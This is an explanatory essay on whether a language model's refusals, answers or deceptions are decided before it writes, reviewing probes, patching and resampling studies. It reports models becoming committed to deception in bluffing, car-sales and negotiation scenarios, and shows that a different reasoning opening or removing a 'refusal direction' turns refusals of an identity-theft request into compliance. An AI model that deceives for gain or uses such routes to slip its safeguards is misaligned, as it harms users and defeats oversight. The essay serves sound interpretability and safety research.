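# Testing whether a language model's behaviour is decided before it writes anything

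## What it would mean for a response to be decided in advance

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. A program picks one piece, appends it, and runs the network again. Chatbots write everything this way, including refusals, computer code and pages of reasoning. The network processes the user's whole message before the first piece of a reply appears. Anyone with a copy of the model can look at the numbers it computed while processing the message, or overwrite them and see what happens. Researchers do both to find out whether a later refusal, answer or action is already settled before the reply begins.

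Whether a response is decided in advance matters in practice because many current models write out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they answer, and people read that reasoning to check on the model. If the answer was already fixed before the reasoning began, the reasoning did not produce it. But "decided" is ambiguous. In one sense, every response is decided in advance, for reasons unrelated to what the model has worked out.

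### From the prompt to the first word

The pieces of text are *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation or special markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that code called a chat template joins the messages of a conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with markers that show who is speaking. For many models, the template ends with a few tokens that open the assistant's turn; without them, the model may continue the user's message. For other models, the prompt ends where the user's turn closes. In both cases, the *pre-response position* is the position of the last prompt token, which comes before anything the model writes, including its reasoning. With a fixed template, this token is typically the same whatever the user asked, so any information about the request in its numbers must have come from earlier in the prompt.

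The network is a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the *hidden state*, or residual-stream activation. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. Each layer adds to the vector twice. First an attention step brings in information from the same position and all earlier ones, and then a small feed-forward network processes that position alone (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Because attention can't use later positions, only the last token's hidden state can contain information from the whole prompt. After the top layer, a final matrix turns that hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted to probabilities.

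A decoding method then picks the next token. *Greedy* decoding always takes the most probable one. Random sampling (*multinomial* sampling in Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*) draws a token according to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens, and temperature 0 means greedy decoding. A *rollout* is one continuation sampled from a prompt.

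### Why determinism settles nothing

Under greedy decoding, the prompt and the model's fixed weights determine the whole reply, including the last line of a long story. This does not imply that the model had the last line ready before it began writing; the millionth digit of π was also determined before anybody computed it. The question is whether the model has already worked out the reply at the pre-response position or does so later.

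Determinism is also a rather fragile property. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model at temperature 0, on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding, which depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order varied with how many other requests the server was handling. After the engineers rewrote the routines so that server load no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts matched, although nothing about the model's planning had changed.

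In the Feynman runs, the wording of the birthplace varied but the birthplace itself did not, since Queens is part of New York City. Anyone who claims that an outcome is decided in advance therefore has to specify whether they mean the exact words or something coarser, such as a refusal.

With random sampling, the prompt doesn't determine the words even in principle. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores, and a selection rule then turns the scores into a token. Suppose a model refuses a certain request in six rollouts out of ten. The hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same in all ten, apart from rounding. They may well contain a strong leaning towards refusal, but they can't contain what separates the six rollouts from the other four, because that depends on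 sampling that hasn't happened yet.

### Probes, steering and patching

A *probe* is a small classifier, here usually linear. Researchers collect hidden states h from many prompts, label each with what the model went on to do, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for one kind of outcome and low for the other. They then test the probe on new prompts. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe may do well by memorising which words occurred. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how researchers therefore introduced control tasks, which attach random labels to words and check how well the same kind of probe learns them.

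*Steering* changes the hidden state instead of reading it. Researchers usually take the average hidden state over one set of inputs, subtract the average over a contrasting set, and treat the result as a direction v, a method summarised in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). While the model runs, they replace h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the change. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model turn down harmless requests, that direction can influence refusals. But a large enough change can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, and it is then less clear what its behaviour shows about how it responds to ordinary prompts.

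*Activation patching* avoids part of that trouble by using states that a real prompt produced. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes it as three runs. The model processes a "clean" prompt, then a "corrupt" one, and then the clean prompt again with one internal value swapped for its counterpart from the corrupt run. If the output changes, the swapped value mattered. In both tasks examined there, the last prompt token had the greatest influence on the model's prediction of the first answer token. (Causal mediation builds on the same swap, splitting the effect of a prompt change into the part that passes through a chosen hidden state and the rest.)

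### Decodable, used, fixed

These tools support three different claims about the pre-response position, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same. An outcome is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the hidden state. The information is *used* if replacing it changes what the model does next. The outcome is *fixed* if it stays the same across rollouts and across changes to the text the model writes before reaching it.

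Suppose a user asks a chat model how to open the lock on a neighbour's shed, and the model refuses. Across many such requests, a probe at the pre-response position predicts refusals almost perfectly, so refusal is decodable. But the probe may be relying on a trace of the word "neighbour's", which happens to correlate with refusals in the data, while the model's refusal depends on other parts of the vector. In that case, erasing the trace would not change the model's refusals, because the model was not using it.

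Now suppose a researcher patches in the hidden state from a prompt about the user's own shed, and the reply changes from "I can't help with that" to "Sure". Here the model does use the state, but the refusal still may not have been fixed in advance. The model might help in three of ten unpatched rollouts. Or it might refuse every time when left alone, but give full instructions once somebody starts its reply with "Sure, first you". In that case, the refusal depends on the reply's opening words, and the hidden state matters mostly because it makes a refusing opening likely.

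An outcome can also be fixed even if the model doesn't use this particular state. The model might refuse in every rollout, whatever opening it is given, even after a researcher overwrites the vector at the last prompt token. The reason would be that later positions attend directly to the word "neighbour's" in the prompt.

A probe can decode information from a model's hidden states that has little effect on the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break down its hidden states at the last prompt token into 16,384 recurring components, or features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with an existing probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False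 answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, against 1% for random features. The probe-only deletions did change the probe's score, so a researcher who checked only that score would have thought the intervention had worked.

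In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models short stories that contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A linear probe at the last prompt token recovered the answer the story supports at least 96.9% of the time in every model, but the models' own answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the question format may explain part of the probe's success, but their follow-up controls make it unlikely to explain all of it.

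Whether the model uses that information depends on the behaviour in question, so anyone claiming that it does needs to specify the behaviour and how much of the state they replaced. In one Qwen model, erasing the direction removed 96% of the difference in next-token probabilities between paired common-sense questions with cause and effect swapped. Moving the state along the same direction had no detectable effect on the answers to the counterintuitive stories, but replacing the entire vector with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the answers the model had got wrong.

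*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) dates a decision differently. It scores "yes" and "no" as possible continuations at successive points before the answer appears, and counts the model as committed from the point where its preference stabilises. In the Qwen3 models it examined, that point came before the written answer in every main condition. The definition is sensible, but the answer may come well after the model has started writing, so this result alone is not evidence about whether the model had decided before it wrote anything.

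### The last prompt token is not a bottleneck

It is tempting to picture the final prompt token as a narrow gate through which everything about the request must pass on its way to the reply. For the first word that is right. For the rest it is wrong, and the arithmetic of generation makes the reason plain. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is

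P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The network computes the first factor from the top-layer hidden state at the pre-response position. It computes each later factor at the position of the latest reply token, where attention reaches the pre-response position and every other token of the prompt. Information can therefore travel from "neighbour's" to the fiftieth word of the reply without passing through the pre-response position. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) found that, in long stretches of reasoning, prompt tokens receive more attention than intermediate reasoning tokens do. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but the model is clearly still using the prompt when it writes later words.

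An outcome that a probe fails to find at the pre-response position may still become detectable later. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) examined which of two documents a model follows when they support different answers. In a Qwen model, a probe on the hidden states where the answer takes shape predicted this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994. Probes at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response did much worse.

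The text a model writes along the way can also affect its behaviour. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) took pieces of reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", which tend to go with long reasoning, and replaced that word with "To" or "First", which tend to go with short reasoning. It also made the opposite swap. It left the next 50 to 200 tokens unchanged and had the model continue from there. The first token, which is partly a matter of chance under random sampling, kept influencing the length of the reasoning even after the reasoning had taken a direction.

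*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguished two explanations for why the hidden state at the end of the prompt would contain information about words far ahead. Under *pre-caching*, the network computes information at one position that is useful only later. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, what it computes for the next token also happens to be useful for later tokens. Only pre-caching resembles planning. The experiments favoured breadcrumbs in small models such as GPT-2, with pre-caching becoming noticeable in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that, in Gemma 2, the features most associated with pre-caching contributed less to forecasts of upcoming tokens than features used to predict the next token did.

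How far ahead a language model looks also depends on the task, so there is probably no single answer. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models writing strings from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, whereas models trained to find paths carried a good deal of information about later tokens.

### The secret number

A user asks a chat model to choose a number between 1 and 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". A few turns later, the user asks which number it chose, and it answers "7". Had the model already chosen 7 when it wrote "DONE"?

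A model that answers "7" when asked later need not have chosen 7 earlier. The later question adds tokens to the conversation, and the network computes new hidden states for them and produces the "7" from those states. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the error of treating such a later report as evidence that the choice already existed. If we run the game many times with greedy decoding up to the final question, and sample only the final answer, every game reaches the question with the same tokens and therefore the same state. One game may still end in 7 and another in 3, because the difference arises at the last step.

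Shkolnikov tried a version of this on two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The models were shown ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and say only "DONE". The experimental software wrote the "DONE" itself so that every game was identical. When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on 8. When the software let a model sample a choice and then wrote that choice into the conversation, later answers followed it in about 99% of cases. So these models can answer consistently with a choice once it is in the text. When asked why they had chosen an option, they gave reasons for whichever one had come up.

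*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a language model could store a number it has chosen but not written. The most likely place seems to be the cache in which servers keep intermediate results for tokens already processed. But the cache's contents are a deterministic function of those tokens, and the paper concludes that an unwritten decision leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware. That is right for a choice that varies between games, but too strong for one that stays the same. A model could in principle compute 7 from the wording of the request every time, and the 7 would then be in the hidden states without appearing in the text.

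In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent which sees only the public conversation cannot both keep a secret that the conversation leaves undetermined and answer consistently with it. The proof compares two games with the same transcript but different secrets, so it does not apply to a host that always picks the same word. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the spread of answers is evidence against a constant hidden number, or at least against one that determined the later reports.

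Consistent answers during the game are no better evidence that the model chose a secret in advance than its report at the end. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows, in which one player guesses the other's five-digit number from hints, against ChatGPT's voice mode. ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five, first doing so between the fourth and seventh turns. They also simulated a host that has no number. After each guess, it randomly draws a number that fits its earlier hints and gives the hint that number requires. This host never contradicts itself, and its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's. A secret that differs from game to game has to be stored somewhere, such as in an outside tool or a chain of thought that the system keeps between turns, and the model has to write it there.

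Suppose a model refuses a request, the user asks when it decided to refuse, and it replies that it knew as soon as it read the request. The refusal was already in the transcript when the model wrote that reply, so the model may have inferred its answer from the transcript instead of recalling an earlier decision.

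## Rerunning the model to see how much the prompt settles

The most direct way to test whether a prompt settles an outcome is to send it many times with random sampling switched on and count the outcomes, which requires no access to the model's hidden states. If a chat model asked how to open the neighbour's shed refuses in 60 of 100 rollouts, its refusal rate is about 0.6, and the prompt has not settled whether it will refuse. The next step is to keep the first sentence of one rollout, let the model write the rest another hundred times, and count again, then do the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The refusal rate will end at 0 or 1, and the sentences at which it moves are the ones that settled the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this token by token and found that the odds of an outcome can change dramatically partway through a text.

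A model can refuse a prompt on every rerun and still sometimes comply with it. If it complies one time in nine on average, there is about a 5% chance that 25 reruns will all be refusals. Such mixed behaviour is fairly common. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that at temperature 1, between 12% and 24% of its harmful prompts, depending on the model, drew a refusal under some random seeds and an answer under others.

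### The best score a probe could get

Because the hidden state can't contain the results of later random draws, there is a limit to how well any probe can do. Write x for the prompt, h for the hidden state at the pre-response position, and p(x) for the probability that the model refuses x. The network computes h from x alone, so for anyone who already knows x, h adds nothing:

P(refusal | x, h) = p(x).

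A probe reads h but not x, so its best possible prediction is the average of p(x) over all the prompts that lead to that h. This can match p(x) if the hidden state keeps everything relevant about the prompt, but it can never be better than p(x). This holds for every layer, for nonlinear probes, and for probes that read all the prompt's tokens at once.

Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts. The model always refuses 40 of them, never refuses another 40, and refuses the last 20 half the time. The researcher samples one reply to each and trains a probe to predict refusals. A perfect probe gets the first 80 right and on average gets half of the other 20 right, so its expected accuracy is (40 + 40 + 10)/100 = 0.90.

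The AUC is higher still. About 50 of the replies will be refusals and about 50 will be answers, with 10 of each coming from the coin-flip prompts. If one refusal and one answer are drawn at random, the probe ranks them correctly unless both came from coin-flip prompts, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In that case the scores tie, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.96 + 0.02 = 0.98. For a fifth of the prompts, nothing in the hidden state predicts whether the model will refuse, but a reader who saw only the AUC would probably conclude that the model decides nearly all its refusals before it starts writing.

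A third measure is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between prompts. Across all 100 replies, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an even split is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within a coin-flip prompt it is also 0.25, and within the others it is 0, so the average within a prompt is 0.05. The remaining 0.20 lies between prompts, which is 80% of the total. In general, with p̄ for the average refusal rate, the share is

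1 − (average of p(x)(1 − p(x))) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calls the general form of this quantity the *ceiling* and proves that no predictor computed from the hidden state can explain more of the variance.

Accuracy is even less informative than AUC. Suppose the model refuses half of a different set of 100 prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The best possible accuracy is again 0.90, but no prompt fully determines whether the model refuses. The AUC falls to 0.90 and the share of variance between prompts to 64%. Somebody has to run each prompt more than once to tell the two sets apart.

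Computing a probe's AUC within each prompt, over several rollouts, is a simple way to check what the probe is picking up. A probe that reads the hidden state at the pre-response position gives every rollout of a prompt the same score, because they all share that state. Its AUC within a prompt is therefore exactly 0.5, whatever its AUC across prompts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) scores probes within tasks for this reason. Its probes read the hidden state after an agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns, when two runs of the same task have diverged and a probe could tell them apart.

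The ceiling depends on how researchers label the outcomes, and some common choices remove it. If they run each prompt once with greedy decoding, the prompt determines the label, and a probe could in principle reach an accuracy of 1. The same is true if they keep only prompts on which the model behaves consistently. In the first example, dropping the 20 coin-flip prompts raises the best possible accuracy from 0.90 to 1, though the model's behaviour on those prompts is as random as before.

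The ceiling on a probe's score also changes with the data, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's representation got worse. Garg trained small networks to estimate an average effect from simulated scientific studies, then probed them for the quantity they needed to weight the studies correctly. On a noisier kind of data, the share of variance the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe did about as well as before relative to that ceiling, covering 78% and then 82% of the gap between it and what the simplest inputs alone predicted. A refusal probe could likewise score worse on borderline requests just because the model's replies to them are more random.

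### Refusals before and after the reasoning is fixed

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, applied repeated sampling to models that write a chain of thought before they reply. They gathered 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five public test sets, and added 500 more borderline ones for this analysis because some models refused nearly everything. They sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five final replies after each chain, for up to 25 replies per prompt. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI and one of the four models they tested, rated every reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full compliance in specific and convincing detail) without seeing the reasoning.

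They then compared the standard deviation of scores across all of a prompt's replies with the standard deviation across replies that share a chain of thought, averaged over the chains. If the prompt fully determined the score, both would be zero. If the prompt left the score undetermined and the chain of thought then determined it, the first would be large and the second near zero.

| Model | Mean compliance score | Average spread, same prompt | Average spread, same prompt and reasoning |
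|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread fell in all four models once the reasoning was held constant. It almost vanished in GPT-OSS-20B, but about half of it remained in the two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 (smaller networks trained on R1's outputs). Some of that remainder may have little to do with refusing, since two compliant replies get different scores if one is more detailed.

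Part of the drop is built into the measure, because a spread computed from five replies tends to be smaller than one computed from 25. Even if a fair coin flip after the reasoning decided the model's behaviour, regardless of what it had written, the average spread would fall from about 0.49 to 0.43. For prompts where only one reply in 25 differs, the built-in drop is more than half. This makes the halving in the DeepSeek models hard to interpret on its own, but the built-in drop is too small to produce GPT-OSS-20B's fall of more than 90%.

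The individual prompts are more convincing than the averages. One asks the model to teach somebody identity theft. In the distilled Llama model, three of the five chains of thought led to a refusal every time, and the other two led to full compliance every time. If the reasoning made no difference and each reply were a coin flip, five groups of five replies would all be unanimous about once in a million tries. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts of this kind in the Llama model and at least 32 in GPT-OSS-20B. On these prompts, whether the model would refuse wasn't settled before it began to reason.

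A model might decide during the reasoning and still reach the same decision every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the small numbers in the table that GPT-OSS-20B decides most of its refusals at the end of the prompt. For example, a model asked to multiply 17 by 23 may write 391 in every rollout, even if it needs the intermediate steps to get there. Repeated sampling would show no spread, but the hidden state at the end of the prompt might still not contain 391.

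A second reason for caution about single prompts is that GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning nearly determines its reply, so 25 replies from five chains of thought are closer to five observations than to 25. If the model complies with a prompt 45% of the time, all five chains will still refuse about one time in twenty.

### The sentence that settles a refusal

When a prompt leaves the outcome open, something in the reply has to close it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out a rule that any such process obeys. Let Φₜ be the probability of the final outcome given the prompt and the first t steps of reasoning. Then

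E[Φₜ₊₁ | the text up to step t] = Φₜ.

The next step may raise or lower the probability of refusal, but the average change is zero. (Such a sequence is called a martingale.) If the refusal rate were expected to rise after the next sentence, the current rate would already be higher, because it averages over all the ways the next sentence could go. The expected squared changes, added up over the whole reply, therefore equal p(x)(1 − p(x)). For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, this total is 0.25, and resampling shows where in the reply the changes happen. If the model had decided by the end of the prompt, p(x) would be 0 or 1 and the total would be zero.

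Yamaguchi and colleagues traced this for 32 prompts per model, choosing prompts whose replies varied widely overall (a spread of at least 0.43) but hardly at all once the reasoning was fixed (0.03 or less). They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and sampled ten completions from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, most of the spread disappeared early, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole chain.

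A direct test of the first sentence's effect started the Llama model's reasoning with various openings of its own and sampled 15 completions from each. For the identity-theft prompt, an opening about "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to an average compliance score of 0.98. With "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused all 15 times. Both openings are about the same request, and neither mentions refusing. In the printed examples, openings that describe a user making a request mostly lead to refusals, while those in which the model takes up the task as its own mostly lead to compliance. Some openings leave the outcome uncertain. One about needing to figure out how to steal somebody's personal information gave an average score of 0.32, with replies of both kinds.

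The openings had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher, R1. The first of the two sentences above gave 1.00 and the second gave 0.13. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned the link between opening and outcome from R1, though they did not test R1.

For these prompts, then, whether the Llama model refuses depends on which opening it samples, and a probe at the pre-response position could only estimate the probability of each opening. Because the first sentence comes so early, an experimenter who looked only at finished transcripts could easily confuse a decision made there with one made before the reply.

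Why do the two models differ? Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model learns to imitate the look of deliberation, while GPT-OSS-20B was trained with rewards to reason about safety policies and may really use its reasoning to reach a verdict. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The models also differ in size, and because the researchers selected prompts separately for each model, the two were tested on different requests. The Llama examples include a tutorial on identity theft, whereas the GPT-OSS-20B examples include a social-media post against surrogacy, which leaves more to weigh up. (When the same researchers removed a "refusal direction" from the hidden states, compliance rose in all four models, though less reliably than in models that don't reason first.)

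### Commitment to deception

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used the same method on a much larger scale to find where a model becomes committed to deception. They built five situations: a card game with bluffing, a maze guide paid by the instruction, an investment adviser on commission, a used-car seller who knows the car's defects, and a job candidate negotiating an offer. The prompts never ask for deception, but the model can gain by it. Software labels each outcome from the true state of the game, for example by checking whether a claim matches the cards.

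They collected 100,000 reasoning traces from four models, cut them at selected sentences, and sampled 50 continuations from each cut. They called a sentence a *deceptive commitment juncture* if it raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 0.3. With 50 samples per cut, the difference between two neighbouring rates has a standard error of at most about 0.1, so a jump of more than 0.3 is unlikely to be noise. In a check against 100 samples per cut, 50 samples placed 94% of the large jumps within one sentence of where 100 samples placed them.

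When a juncture occurred, it came late, on average 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. This is good evidence that a model can become committed to deception long after the prompt ends. We can't tell from these traces how often that happens, because Merrill and Srivastava kept a starting situation only if the model had responded to it both honestly and deceptively, and then took one trace of each kind. This excluded situations in which the model always deceives or never does.

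Many deceptive traces had no juncture. The share with one ranged from 58% in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B down to 16% in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the others may have drifted towards deception gradually. But if a model already deceives in 80% of rollouts, its rate can't jump by 0.3 unless it dips first. In the job negotiation, only 7% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive traces contain a jump up, while 82% of its honest ones contain a drop of the same size. We would expect this if the model was already likely to invent a better offer when the prompt ended, and had to change course to be honest. The distilled Qwen-7B shows the reverse in the maze, with jumps in 82% of deceptive traces and drops in 2% of honest ones. The maze result should be treated with caution, since the software counts any move off the shortest path as deceptive, and some of those moves are probably just bad navigation.

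The outcome can still be influenced even just before a juncture. Merrill and Srivastava took prefixes after which the distilled Qwen-7B usually deceived, and steered a small set of its attention heads towards honesty for the next 50 tokens. The rate of deception fell from 63% to 52%.

### When an answer stops changing

Refusals and lies are easy to count because each either happens or doesn't. For questions with a definite answer, researchers can also test what the model would say if it had to answer immediately. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* did this at every token with "yes" and "no", which together held at least 88% of the probability. It dated commitment from the point where Qwen3-4B's preference between them settled permanently. The paper used greedy decoding, so resampling would not have helped, because a run restarted from its midpoint reproduces the same ending.

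When asked whether four numbers add up to an even total, the model committed about 17 tokens before it stated its verdict, which came around token 43. For part of that lead, the model had already written the answer in other words, because the reply format required the total, and then "even" or "odd", before the verdict. The model committed much earlier in a second task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another. The lead was 31 tokens and the verdict came around token 37, so the preference typically settled about five tokens into the reply, probably before the model had finished its first addition. The model got 84% of these questions right, but its early preference also matched its eventual answer when that answer was wrong, so early commitment isn't evidence that the model has worked out the correct answer.

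Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the same point in longer reasoning about mathematics, logic and science. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, closed it, added a phrase to elicit the final answer, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it. Confidence tended to rise in one leap, and they call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B, that rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the test set, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Much of the text after the boundary sounds like hesitation or checking, but it did not change the answer.

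We can't tell from these percentages how often the answer was available at the end of the prompt. Scalena and colleagues wanted cases in which reasoning helped, so they excluded every trace where the model answered correctly with no reasoning. In a sample chosen this way, commitment will always fall somewhere inside the reasoning.

They also tested the boundary on competition problems by changing 20% of the numbers in the text by up to 5. When they changed numbers before the boundary and cut off everything after it, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. So the reasoning before the boundary matters much more, but the later text also matters, since changing half its numbers led to a different answer in 28% of runs. The comparison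 is uneven, because they didn't test a damaged beginning followed by an intact ending, which might have let the model recover.

Zhou and colleagues show that such recovery happens. They took 90 points in a small distilled DeepSeek model's reasoning on mathematics problems where it would have answered correctly if stopped, and inserted a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was then correct only 32% of the time when forced to answer right away, but 94% of the time when allowed to keep reasoning, almost exactly as often as without the false correction. Scalena's boundary tracks the answer a model would give if stopped now, which can differ from the answer it will end up with. Reasoning that changes nothing in an ordinary run may still be useful, because it may be the same reasoning that repairs the answer after a mistake.

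How early a model can give its final answer varies a lot with the model and the task. In the five models examined by *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model could first produce its final answer. By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after the first step of its reasoning on school mathematics problems. At that point, the model could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually got right.

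Failure on hard problems is often predictable much sooner. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, took wrong solutions to difficult mathematics problems from two Qwen3 models and sampled up to 16 new continuations from points along each one. For more than half of the wrong solutions, the success rate was 10% or less given the problem alone and stayed at or below 10% at every later point they checked. For those problems, the prompt comes close to settling that the model will fail, though the model may still give a different wrong answer or go wrong in a different place each time.

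## Reading features of the coming response from the prompt state

Repeated sampling shows how much of the response the prompt determines, but not how much the model has computed before it starts writing. To measure that, researchers train probes to predict features of the response from the hidden state at the pre-response position. These experiments don't alter the model, so they can show that a feature is decodable, but not that the model uses the information.

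### Training the probe

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a chat model will solve a maths problem. The researcher has the model answer several thousand problems, either once each with greedy decoding or several times each with random sampling, and labels each problem by whether its single answer was right or by the share of its answers that were right. The researcher then runs the model on each prompt again without generating any text and saves the hidden state of the last prompt token after every layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 vectors per problem. The researcher trains a separate probe for each layer on most of the problems and tests it on the rest.

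Small choices in this procedure can inflate the score. All rollouts of one problem share the same hidden state, so if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the probe can do well by memorising problems. Choosing the best of 32 probes by their test scores will also make that probe look better than it is. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) therefore set aside 10,000 trivia questions just for choosing the layer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) also tried several of the chat template's closing tokens, chose the combination of layer and token on separate validation data, and ran the test once.

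The choice of comparison matters even more. Guessing is right half the time on balanced data, but reading the question can be enough to do better. A *text-only baseline* is a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, not the model's hidden states. If it predicts the outcome as well as the probe does, the probe's success is no evidence that the model has computed anything about its response.

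### Length, story characters and other attributes

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, cast the net widest. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with the base models from which developers had made them. Their probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, tried to predict six things about a greedy response:

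- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would pick in a multiple-choice question after explaining itself
- whether its pick on harder questions would be right
- whether it would correctly back or doubt a factual statement

The study excluded stories that named the animal in the first two words and answers that opened with the chosen option, so that the first word alone could not reveal the result.

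The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values for the chat models and more weakly for the base models. On the other four attributes, the probes clearly beat chance, and they still did so when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another for the same task. When the models were asked to estimate the length of their own replies, the base models' estimates had almost no relation to the real lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better.

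Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan at least part of the response as soon as they have read the prompt. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, mainly because they compared their probes with chance rather than with a text-only baseline. One of their prompts asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, and a person could tell from the question alone that the reply will run to several paragraphs. Likewise, a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a duck than a camel.

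The data also mix hidden states from the end of the prompt with states from partway through the response. Dong and colleagues added the second kind to get more examples, cutting responses off a few tokens before the word that revealed the feature. One model continued a story about a car with "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot". Predicting the animal from the state at "chatty" is much easier than predicting it from the end of the prompt. A separate analysis by position suggests that this doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy, since accuracy for the animal and for correctness was high early in the response, dipped in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret the dip as a shift from overall planning to local word choice. But later tokens can still attend to the prompt, so the dip doesn't mean that any information was lost.

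### Whether the answer will be right

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) included a text-only baseline in *Knowing Before Saying*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to use a chain of thought to solve problems from three maths collections: algebra questions (AQuA), olympiad problems, and Chinese school exercises (cn-k12). For each model and collection, they assembled 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems, half of which the model had solved. The probe took the model's internal state at the last prompt token as input. The baseline was BERT, an older language model that classifies text well, and its input was the text of the prompt.

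| Model | Problems | BERT, text only | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% |
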